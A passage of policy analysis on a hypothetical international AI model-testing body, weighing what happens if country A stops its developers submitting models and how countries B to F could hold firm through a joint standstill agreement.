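The most serious loss would come if A broke its promise and stopped its developers from submitting models. The body would still have its staff, savings and records, but few new models to test. A lawsuit would probably outlast the commercial life of the model in dispute.

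If A broke the promise, each of its developers would lose access worth about €545 million on a model like the one in the table, because B to F wouldn't let it sell the model without approval. That is far more than any deposit the body could keep, but the companies would bear the loss while the government made the decision. A government that saw the model as a security risk might accept that loss, particularly if it expected B to F to give in.

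B to F could make that less likely by agreeing in advance that none of them would unilaterally admit an unapproved model, for example during the first 90 days of a dispute. Their banks and hospitals would have to wait for new models, so the agreement would come under pressure at home. They could keep using models that were already approved, but these would fall another generation behind A's roughly every six months.
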